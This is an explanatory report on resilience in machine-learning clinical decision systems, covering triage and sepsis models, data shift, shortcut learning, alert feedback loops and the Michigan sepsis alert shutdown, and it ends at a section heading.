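# Resilience in AI-based clinical decision systems: data shift, human oversight and ethical obligations

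## Clinical decision systems and the meaning of resilience

A clinical decision system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, risk estimate, alert or recommendation about a particular patient. Early versions applied rules written by experts. This report concerns systems based on machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients and the software applies it to new ones. Hospitals use such systems to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to help radiologists read scans, and emergency services can use them to rank incoming calls. Developers usually validate a model once, on one body of data, but the patients, equipment and treatments around it keep changing. Resilience is, roughly, the capacity to keep care safe when these changes or other unplanned events occur. Researchers disagree about whether this capacity belongs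 to the software or to the whole service that uses it.

*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) illustrates the problem with an emergency call. A professor calls a dispatch center because a 20-year-old student is struggling to breathe. The call-taker enters what the professor can report, including that the student has no known chronic respiratory disease, and a triage model rates the case as not life-threatening. The center sends a basic life support ambulance, and the student dies during transport. An autopsy finds a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. She had recently started taking an oral contraceptive, which raises the risk of such clots, but nobody had entered this information. The example is an illustration and the paper cites no real incident behind it, so it is not evidence of how often such cases occur.

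On these facts, it is hard to say that the software malfunctioned. Most breathless 20-year-olds are not dying, and a low rating may have been reasonable given the answers entered. Sáez and colleagues ask whether the system should have warned that its rating was uncertain or prompted the call-taker for more information. They also move the call to March 2020 and make the cause an infection with SARS-CoV-2, whose effects doctors did not yet know. A model trained on pre-pandemic records could have made the same mistake, but this time more questions to the professor would not have supplied the missing knowledge, because medicine as a whole did not yet have it.

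### How a model is trained, used and measured

To build such a triage model, developers collect records of past calls and label each with the outcome they want to predict, such as whether the hospital later diagnosed a life-threatening condition. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Testing the model on the same records would overstate its performance, so developers hold some back. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical split of 70% for training and 30% for testing. In a common variant, cross-validation, developers divide the data into, for example, ten parts and train ten times, each time testing on the part left out. Both are forms of internal validation, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients.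 External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from other institutions or other years.

Once in service, the software takes its inputs from the electronic health record or from what someone types, computes a score for the patient, and notifies a clinician if the score exceeds an alert threshold. The model can use only what somebody has recorded. Two young women may have identical entries when one is having a panic attack and the other has a clot in her lung, and no algorithm can tell them apart from those entries alone. Statisticians call the resulting minimum error rate the Bayes error. It can be lowered with more information, but not with more computing power. In the dispatch case, a single question about medication might have been enough, if the professor or the student could answer it.

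Several measures describe how well such a system performs, and an example with invented numbers can illustrate them. Suppose 1,000 people ring with breathlessness and 50 of them have a life-threatening cause.

| | Life-threatening | Not life-threatening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Score below the alert threshold | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

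Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity both seem fairly high. The student is one of the ten patients the system missed. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, since the system is right about 895 of the 1,000 callers and a system that never raised an alert would be right about 950.

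People choose the alert threshold. Lowering it might catch 47 of the 50 seriously ill callers, but would cause 285 false alarms instead of 95. Sensitivity would rise to 94% and positive predictive value would fall to about 14%, with no change to the model. These measures cannot determine whether catching seven more patients is worth 190 more urgent runs to people who did not need them, because that depends on how many ambulances the center has.

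The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 callers form 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean the model ranks 42,750 of them correctly. Alkan and colleagues cite a model that estimates which people with a first episode of psychosis will not recover from their symptoms. Its AUROC was 0.74 in cross-validation and 0.73 on patients from other sites, a reassuringly small drop, though they add that relatively few studies report both internal and external validation.

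A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. If a fault halved every score, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but a caller with a true risk of 20% would be scored at 10% and might fall below the threshold. Alkan and colleagues cite a recommendation to check calibration on at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, which at the rate in the table means 4,000 callers.

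### Reliability and robustness

All these figures hold for the test conditions. Writers on AI often use "reliability", "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably to describe what may happen beyond those conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the three with definitions adapted from an international standard. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. Resilience means withstanding unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in environment or use, and degrading "safely and gracefully" when necessary. A triage model is reliable if it rates ordinary calls as well in its second year as in its first. It is robust if it also copes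 with callers who cannot give a temperature or a medical history. Neither property would have helped much with a new virus in March 2020, which was the kind of unexpected change that resilience covers.

Robustness and resilience are hard to tell apart in NIST's framework, which counts uses "not initially anticipated" under robustness. Elsewhere, the framework describes resilience more narrowly, as the return to normal function after an unexpected event. Its wider definition of resilience matters for medicine because it covers both AI systems and "the ecosystems in which they are deployed". NIST is now revising the framework.

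Robustness also has many meanings. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the resilience of models to variations and perturbations, thus defining one disputed term by the other. The review extracted 526 combinations of medical field, data type, model type and kind of robustness from 274 publications, and sorted the kinds of robustness into eight categories. The most common, at 27%, was robustness to disturbed inputs, such as a blurred image. The others concern missing data, wrong labels in the training records, outcomes that are rare in those records, the selection of input features, the choice and tuning of the model, new populations or sites, and deliberate attacks. Researchers had studied missing data mainly in models built on clinical records, and attacks only in deep learning, which uses many-layered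 neural networks.

Calling a model robust therefore means little unless we specify what it is robust to. All eight kinds of robustness concern the data and the model, not what a call-taker does with a wrong rating. The search may partly explain this. Balendran and colleagues searched for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and they acknowledge that terms such as "resilience" and "reliability" might have produced different studies. They also searched in March 2023, too early to find much on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

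### Resilience in safety science

Safety researchers applied the word "resilience" to organizations well before it reached medical AI. Resilience engineering developed in the 2000s from the study of aviation, power plants, anesthesia and other work in which mistakes can have serious consequences. It starts from the premise that nobody can list every hazard in advance, so safety depends partly on how people cope with surprise. Erik Hollnagel, one of its leading figures, defines resilience in *RAG – The Resilience Analysis Grid* as a system's ability to adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, so that required operations continue in both expected and unexpected conditions. On this view, resilience is something a system does, and counting accidents does not measure it, since a dispatch center with no avoidable deaths last year may just have been lucky. The grid instead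 assesses four abilities: to respond, to monitor, to anticipate and to learn.

Responding means acting effectively in both regular and irregular conditions. A call-taker who hears that the student cannot finish a sentence sends an advanced crew despite the low rating. Monitoring means watching short-term developments and revising the picture of risk. The center compares each week's low ratings with what ambulance crews found on arrival, and notices when crews are upgrading more of them than usual. Anticipating means looking further ahead. In February 2020, a center that followed the reports from abroad could have expected breathless callers unlike any in its model's training records and decided beforehand how to handle them. Learning requires a correct account of what happened and why. In the student's case, the autopsy report would go back to the dispatch center, which would add a question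 about hormonal contraception to its script for breathlessness.

Hollnagel (2010) holds that a system lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at others. By this standard, a center that responds very well to every call it recognizes as urgent is not resilient if it never finds out which calls it wrongly rated as low urgency.

David Woods thought the term had become so popular that its technical meanings needed sorting out. His *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015) distinguishes four senses. Resilience as rebound is the return to normal after a disruption, as when a hospital restores its alert software after a power failure. In the second sense, resilience is a synonym for robustness, the ability to absorb foreseen disturbances. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds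 what the system was built for, as when a dispatch center puts a physician on the phones to handle calls that fit no protocol. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adjusting to successive changes over years. For a hospital, that means keeping the staff, the data and the contractual freedom to replace a model once the diagnostic codes, the software vendor and the patients have all changed.

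More of one kind of resilience can mean less of another. *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example that composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder. Similarly, a triage model built deep into a center's call system may run more steadily than a stand-alone program but may be harder to switch off when it goes wrong.

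### Two definitions for medical AI

Sáez and colleagues treat resilience as a property of the AI itself. They define resilient AI as AI that can adapt and react, automatically or semiautomatically, to unprecedented, uncertain or undesired situations, both while developers train it and while clinicians use it. They use "adapt" to mean that new information changes what the model has learned, and "react" to mean that the software gives its user appropriate information for the decision. They group their requirements for resilient AI under training, prediction, production and regulation.

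During training, the software should detect faulty data and use any information the faults carry. For example, when emergency staff rushed patients with severe COVID-19 into intensive care, the usual laboratory tests were missing from the record, and their absence indicated how ill the patients were. Training should also identify regions of the data where similar patients had different outcomes, and reflect how serious users consider each type of error. When making a prediction, the system should state how uncertain it is, explain its output, detect missing or implausible inputs, and show comparable past patients whose outcomes are known. The production block covers routine use, during which the system should continuously measure its performance on current patients, watch for data shift (a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use), and update itself. The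 regulatory requirements concern the rules that would allow such updates, ideally without a new assessment of the product each time. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and lets designers choose how to achieve this.

They then replay the student's call with a system that meets these requirements. Its developers have trained it on ten years of call transcripts, in chronological batches, so that recent patterns count for more than old ones. The system marks the call as highly uncertain and asks for relevant facts, such as drugs taken or recent anxiety attacks. If it gets no answer and the center has no access to her health record, it classifies the case as life-threatening by default. Later it detects that its performance has dropped for newborns and older adults, links the drop to drug-resistant infections, and suggests retraining.

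The better ending depends on the first step, which is less certain to work than the replay suggests. The imagined system estimates its uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same case through a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. A network trained on thousands of breathless young women, nearly all of whom turned out to be fine, may return much the same low score on every run. The results would vary little, so the system would not flag the call as uncertain and no question would follow. Sáez and colleagues describe a desired system but do not test one, so the example illustrates their requirements and leaves open whether current methods can meet them.

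In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) ask what a hospital would have to show to justify continued trust in a system that keeps changing. They propose a framework called Socio-Technical Resilience Assurance for Intelligent Clinical Systems (STRAICS). It treats the model, the people who use it and the procedures around them as one system, which has to withstand expected stresses, adapt safely and sustain its performance in unforeseen conditions. An auditor following STRAICS would confirm that an oversight policy exists, but would also watch clinicians at work and simulate problems such as a rapid fall in the model's performance or a failed data feed.

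The framework is not quite settled. Al-Horani and Tadesse first give it three dimensions: technical robustness, explanations that let people monitor the system meaningfully, and integration into the organization. Later they evaluate systems across four domains. Technical resilience covers resistance to data shift and recovery after a failure. Clinical integration covers how well the system fits clinicians' work and the quality of the decisions that people and software reach together. Organizational resilience is the institution's ability to notice anomalies and learn from them. The fourth, regulatory-economic resilience, is the ability to keep a system going as rules and payment schemes change. This stretches the meaning of resilience rather far, because losing reimbursement for triage software is a real problem for a hospital but a different kind of problem from putting a patient in the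 wrong ambulance. Al-Horani and Tadesse also say that future research has to validate STRAICS across healthcare settings, and that it may be too expensive for rural and safety-net hospitals.

### Fixed models, self-adapting models and the service around them

The two definitions lead to different judgments of a dispatch center whose triage model never changes. Sáez and colleagues treat the static model as the conventional approach that resilient AI should replace. They do allow that, at the simplest level, resilient software could merely stop or warn its users, which a model with fixed parameters can also do. But even without such warnings, the center could have all four of Hollnagel's abilities, because people can supply those abilities. Call-takers can override a rating, a physician can review the week's misses, and in March 2020 a manager could have told everyone to disregard the software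 for breathless callers. Al-Horani and Tadesse describe something close to this for a sepsis warning system. When its performance falls outside preset limits, the hospital may adapt by returning temporarily, under clinicians' supervision, to an earlier, validated version that stays unchanged.

This works only if somebody discovers that the ratings are wrong and has the authority and time to act. These conditions are easy to overlook. The professor's call did not meet the first one, because the available information gave the call-taker little more reason than the software to suspect an embolism. People who see only the same entries as the software add little protection. Al-Horani and Tadesse also cite several studies in which clinical models performed worse over time even though their code had not changed, so a center that freezes its model still has to monitor it.

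A model that adapts itself can get worse through catastrophic forgetting, in which retraining on new data erases something the model used to do well. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an imaging model that no longer recognizes rare tumors after an update, and Sáez and colleagues name the same danger. Their replay is exposed to it because pulmonary embolism in a 20-year-old is rare and the imagined training gives recent calls extra weight. After one bad winter of respiratory infections, the model could lose the pattern. It would then work better for the season's typical caller and worse for the student, and its overall accuracy might even rise.

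A second danger is that the model influences the records it learns from. Suppose an alert leads clinicians to treat a patient early and sepsis never develops. Unless retraining accounts for the treatment, it will count the alert as a false alarm and lower the scores of similar patients. Al-Horani and Tadesse list feedback loops of this general kind among the failure modes of continuously deployed clinical AI. They also point out that when each hospital adapts a shared model, the variants multiply and it becomes harder to trace who is responsible for which one.

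Frequent updates also make human supervision harder. Dispatchers who have learned over a year that the software underrates young women know when to distrust it, but an update can suddenly move the errors elsewhere, so that what they have learned no longer applies. Frequent updates also leave less evidence for judging each version. At the error rates in the table, a version used for 1,000 calls produces ten missed cases, and the count starts again with the next version.

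Adaptation inside the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a resilient service, because people can sometimes do the adapting and the wrong adaptation can remove protection that the service had. This does not show that self-adapting models do more harm than fixed ones. Neither paper measures how often either kind has weakened a real service, and a frozen model could easily be the worse choice in a fast-moving epidemic. The requirements of Sáez and colleagues are best read as a list of what software might contribute to resilience, and that contribution should be judged where clinicians use the software.

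From here on, resilience means the capacity of a system, including the people who use it, to keep care acceptably safe under unexpected conditions, and to adapt and recover. Robustness means stable performance under a specified range of changes in inputs or setting. Reliability means consistently performing as required under stated conditions of use. A developer can test a model for reliability and robustness before any hospital buys it, but resilience also depends on staffing, authority and habits, which differ between hospitals. To define "acceptably safe", someone has to decide how many missed cases, and of what kind, the service can tolerate. A center that sent an advanced crew to every breathless caller would miss very few embolisms, but it would soon have no crew left for a cardiac arrest.

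## How changes in data make a model fail

A model applies the pattern it found in its training records to every new patient. It can therefore fail without any fault in the software, simply because the new patients no longer fit the pattern. To describe this precisely, let X stand for a patient's features, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and Y for the outcome, which equals 1 for a patient who has it and 0 for one who doesn't. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome. Data shift is then a change in P(X, Y) between training and use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

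P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of patients who arrive. Most clinical models estimate P(Y|X), the risk of the outcome for a patient with given features. P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of features among patients with and without it.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library of the same name for analyzing data shift, defines three pure cases. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In prevalence shift, which the paper calls prior shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Shifts in real hospitals are rarely pure, but the pure cases show which properties of a model hold under each kind of shift.

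| Shift | Clinical cause | Ranking of patients | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | An urban hospital takes over rural practices | Still correct if the model's risks were correct, though the AUROC can move | Holds under the same condition |
| Prevalence | Influenza season begins | Intact | Spoiled |
| Concept | A new treatment changes the course of a disease | Sometimes spoiled | Spoiled |

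Prevalence shift does not change the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without it, and both distributions stay the same. Covariate shift can change the AUROC even when every predicted risk is right. For example, if a ward starts admitting only frail patients, those who will have the outcome are harder to distinguish from those who won't. In practice, the model's predicted risks are least reliable for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, and covariate shift may make such patients more common.

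A concept shift can be mild or severe. If a new drug cut every patient's odds of a heart attack by the same factor, a model would still rank patients correctly by risk, but its predicted risks would be too high. If the drug helped only some patients, the ranking would be wrong too. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, give the example of cardiovascular risk models that drifted out of calibration as more people took statins, which lower cholesterol.

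The categories overlap, because a pure prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X). A cough means a higher risk of influenza in January than in July, even if influenza patients cough just as much in both months. A hospital therefore can't identify which shift it has from poor calibration alone.

### A worked example of falling prevalence

When a disease is less common in a new hospital, a model's positive predictive value can fall even if its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. For example, a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% might be used in a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it, so its positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. In a second hospital, where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, it flags 16 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without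 it. The positive predictive value is then 16 out of 114, or 14%, so nurses there would find about one alert in seven justified, compared with nearly one in two at the first hospital.

The predicted risk of an individual patient needs a correction too, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Dividing the rule for Y = 1 by the rule for Y = 0 gives

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

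The left side is the patient's odds of having the outcome. The first ratio on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the patient's features point to the outcome. The last ratio is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the features. Under a pure prevalence shift the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The prior odds fall from 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, to 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. The patient's new odds are 0.429 × 0.0204/0.111, or about 0.079, which corresponds to a risk of about 7%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. But if the alert threshold is a risk of 20%, this patient no longer triggers an alert.

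The correction works only if the model was well calibrated at the old prevalence and P(X|Y) is the same in both hospitals. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose that 310 of every 1,000 patients in the first hospital are frail and have a 30% risk of sepsis, while the other 690 have a 1% risk. About 100 develop sepsis. In the second hospital, only 34 of every 1,000 patients are frail and each group has the same risk as before, so about 20 develop sepsis. Prevalence has again fallen from 10% to 2%, but this time because frail patients are scarcer, which is a covariate shift. A frail patient in the second hospital still has a 30% risk, but the correction would wrongly cut the estimate to 7%.

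We can distinguish these two situations by the share of sepsis patients who are frail, but not by prevalence figures. In the first hospital, 93 out of 100 sepsis patients are frail, compared with only about 10 out of 20 in the second. Under a pure prevalence shift, the share would have stayed the same.

Changes in billing can also break the assumption. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, describes the effect of new codes and payment groups for sepsis introduced by the US Medicare and Medicaid agency. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold, while the reported mortality of these patients fell. The fall in mortality suggests that hospitals had begun to code milder cases as sepsis. If so, both the number of "septic" patients and their typical condition had changed,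 and correcting by prior odds would have raised everyone's predicted risk because of a change that had little to do with infection.

### Shortcut learning

During training, a model can learn to use any cue that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to disease. In shortcut learning, it relies on signs of the hospital, scanner or staff that happen to accompany the diagnosis. Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital where 30% show pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 2% do. A model that recognized only which hospital each image came from, and gave all images from the first hospital one score and all images from the second a lower one, would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the pooled images (counting ties as half). Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as chance.

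This invented case resembles a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which Finlayson and colleagues cite. Zech's team trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from several sites with different pneumonia rates. The networks failed to generalize to outside hospitals whose rates differed from those in the training data. A different rate alone would spoil calibration but not the ranking of patients by risk. Pooling sites with different rates also makes an image's site predictive of pneumonia, so a network can reduce its training error by learning to identify the site.

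In a 2019 study of hip fractures, Badgeley and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly. They gave their network only the raw X-rays, but it still learned to detect the scanner's model and brand and the date of the order, and depended heavily on them. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on these variables, so that they no longer helped predict a fracture, diagnostic performance dropped significantly. Markings on the skin can also act as a shortcut. Winkler and colleagues showed a commercial melanoma detector the same lesions before and after someone had marked them with a surgical skin marker, and its specificity differed by up to 40%. Such a detector might therefore perform differently in a dermatology clinic, where staff often mark lesions, than in a general practice where they don't.

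Ordinary internal validation misses shortcuts because the held-out images contain the same cues as the training images. A shortcut causes errors when the link between the cue and the disease changes, for example when a hospital moves its portable scanner from the emergency department to a routine clinic. This is a concept shift in the cue the model relies on, even though the disease itself looks the same.

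These older experiments used networks trained for a single task, so their figures do not apply to the foundation models now adapted to medical images. Foundation models could still fail by the same mechanism, however. Pretraining on a wide range of images may make more useful features available, but if developers then adapt the model with one hospital's labels, training still rewards reliance on a scanner mark that predicts those labels. Badgeley's matching test would work for these models too, since it needs only images, labels and a record of how staff took each image.

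### Missing tests, new codes and new equipment

Doctors order tests because something worries them, so the existence of a result carries information apart from its value. Agniel and colleagues found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital then adds a test to the standard bundle for every new admission, the order no longer indicates concern. A model that learned to treat the order as a warning will overstate the risk of patients who were tested only as routine.

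A missing test can also be informative, but its meaning depends on why nobody did it. A young man with a sprained wrist has no blood results because he doesn't need them. Sáez and colleagues described severe COVID-19 patients who had none because staff rushed them into intensive care and had no time for tests. Software that fills every gap with a normal value treats both kinds of patient as healthy. A model trained to use the pattern of missing tests can do better, but only while the reasons for the gaps stay the same.

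Adding laboratory results to a model can harm patients who have none. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied such an update, and one of its experiments flagged patients with the top 20% of scores. Among admitted patients without laboratory tests, the share flagged was 72% to 80% lower in all five racial groups than after ordinary retraining without the new data. Among admitted patients with tests, the share rose in every group. The researchers also tried freezing the original model and adding a separate term for the laboratory results. This kept untested patients in their original order, but the model flagged only 7.3% of the admitted patients among them because tested patients moved above them on the alert list. The gap closed when the researchers adjusted the list itself, but not when they changed the model.

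Changes in record-keeping can suddenly alter a model's inputs. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, which found that when the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in prevalence by more than 20%, although people's health had not suddenly changed. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a model of mortality in intensive care that deteriorated abruptly when the hospital replaced its data management software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. After researchers modified the data input, the model could work with both programs.

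New laboratory equipment can change what a result means. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only in people having a heart attack. High-sensitivity tests are positive in a wider range of conditions. A model trained on results from the older tests would overestimate the chance of a heart attack when a new test is positive.

The definition of the outcome can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, describes how international guidelines in 2016 replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation, such as fever, with one based on organ dysfunction. Validation studies have since found that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. Retraining on all available records would not solve this unless somebody first relabeled the older records to match the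 new definition.

A model can fail because the records have become more accurate. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 gestational diabetes screening records covering four years. In the first two years, inconsistent coding mixed up positive and negative cases, and simulated audits then corrected the errors. Models trained on the early records generalized poorly to the later, accurate ones.

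### When an alert prevents the outcome it predicted

A model can also cause data shift. When a patient survives because of an alert, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how such records affect retraining.

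In their preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid's team divided the records into ten equal periods, trained a mortality model on one period and simulated its use in the next. For a set share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if an alert had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. With the alert threshold set for 90% sensitivity, and only 5% of correct predictions preventing a death, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when the altered records made dangerous signs look safer.

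In the published version of the study by Vaid and colleagues, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after a single retraining, depending on how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. The researchers tried two remedies: giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, and removing those patients from the training data. In the preprint's mortality simulation, these mostly restored a measure of precision but not the lost specificity.

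One model can also damage the training data for another. The records used for a second simulation included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them after an acute kidney injury. When half the correct alerts from a kidney injury model prevented the injury, the records contained 185 fewer deaths. A mortality model trained on these altered records had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how often an alert would save someone, which Vaid and colleagues acknowledge hospitals rarely know in advance. They tested only models that predict yes-or-no outcomes from tabular intensive care data. The simulations show how the loop could work and that modest success could be enough to start it, but they don't measure the loop in a hospital.

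Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, later simulated what happens when a published model is not retrained. They let some of its alerts lead to treatment and some of those treatments prevent the predicted outcome, then scored the model against the resulting outcomes. Its measured AUROC dropped as treatment became more frequent and effective, although its predictions were as good as before. In a further simulation, raising the probability of intervention by 0.16 biased the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model because its alerts had led to successful treatment.

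Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them to the observed count. If 100 patients trigger an alert, 20 have the outcome and treatment prevented another 10, the positive predictive value is 30% rather than the observed 20%. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations, but a hospital would need a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients could bias that estimate. A randomized trial avoids that problem. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that a trial's untreated control group gives an unbiased AUROC. They also show why pooling all the patients gives a biased one. If the trial treats half the patients, only a quarter of the weight in the pooled AUROC comes from comparisons between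 untreated patients.

The loop can also work in the opposite direction, when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The hospital refuses ECMO, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. After retraining on such cases, the model gives the next similar patient a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save these patients, but the hospital's records can't show this because none of them receive it.

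A model can worsen outcomes for a group of patients while its AUROC holds steady or rises. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed any outcomes. The same change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on whether the model directs treatment toward the patients who stand to gain from it, so a hospital that checks only whether a model's accuracy lasts could miss the harm.

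### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

The best-known shutdown of a clinical model because of data shift happened in April 2020 at the University of Michigan's hospital, which was using a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts, and the committee that governs clinical AI there turned the alert off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs that committee, attribute the spurious alerts to pandemic-related changes in the hospital's patients. They add that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". In the terms used above, this was both a covariate shift and a concept shift, because the patients were different and a fever was now more likely to come from a virus.

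In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression by comparing sepsis alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals each day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients triggering an alert | 9% | 21% |

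The nurses were right that alerts had increased. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. This doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day, which may have been false or may have come from patients who were very ill with COVID-19.

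Switching off the alert could still have been the right decision. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when hospitals are short of staff, and that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. A correct warning that a COVID-19 patient was deteriorating could therefore have prompted the wrong treatment. Michigan's hospital was able to respond within weeks because nurses could report the problem and a committee had the authority to act.

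### How much models decline over time

The pandemic was an abrupt shift, and slower ones are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a 2022 study, trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. This is a moderate decline for a model that was not updated for most of a decade, though staff on a busy unit would soon notice seven extra false alarms per 100 admissions.

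Retraining can help when a model's performance declines after the data change. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones after the data shifts of the pandemic. It also cites work on intensive care records in which repeated updates increased false positives while the AUROC seemed stable. In that work, retraining on the full history of data maintained performance better than updating on recent data alone.

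Some models have shown no clear decline. *Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) followed a kidney injury model through successive COVID-19 variants and concluded that it remained accurate. The model's calibration error (zero is perfect) was 0.02 in the first wave, 0.08 with Delta and 0.12 with Omicron. The differences were not statistically significant, but the interval for Omicron ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the results are compatible with either stable or considerably worsening calibration.

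A model's performance can also improve during an upheaval. Fernández-Narro and colleagues analyzed 2,574,230 emergency calls from the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025, and trained models to predict from dispatchers' notes whether a call involved an immediate threat to life. Because the protocol and record system changed at the end of 2014, models trained only on that year's notes generalized worst. But performance peaked in 2020, regardless of which years the training data came from. The researchers attributed this peak to lockdown, which removed many injuries and routine emergencies and left a more uniform set of calls that was easier to classify. A dispatch center that used its 2020 results as the baseline could have mistaken the return of ordinary calls for a decline in the model.

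## Why the same model performs differently from hospital to hospital

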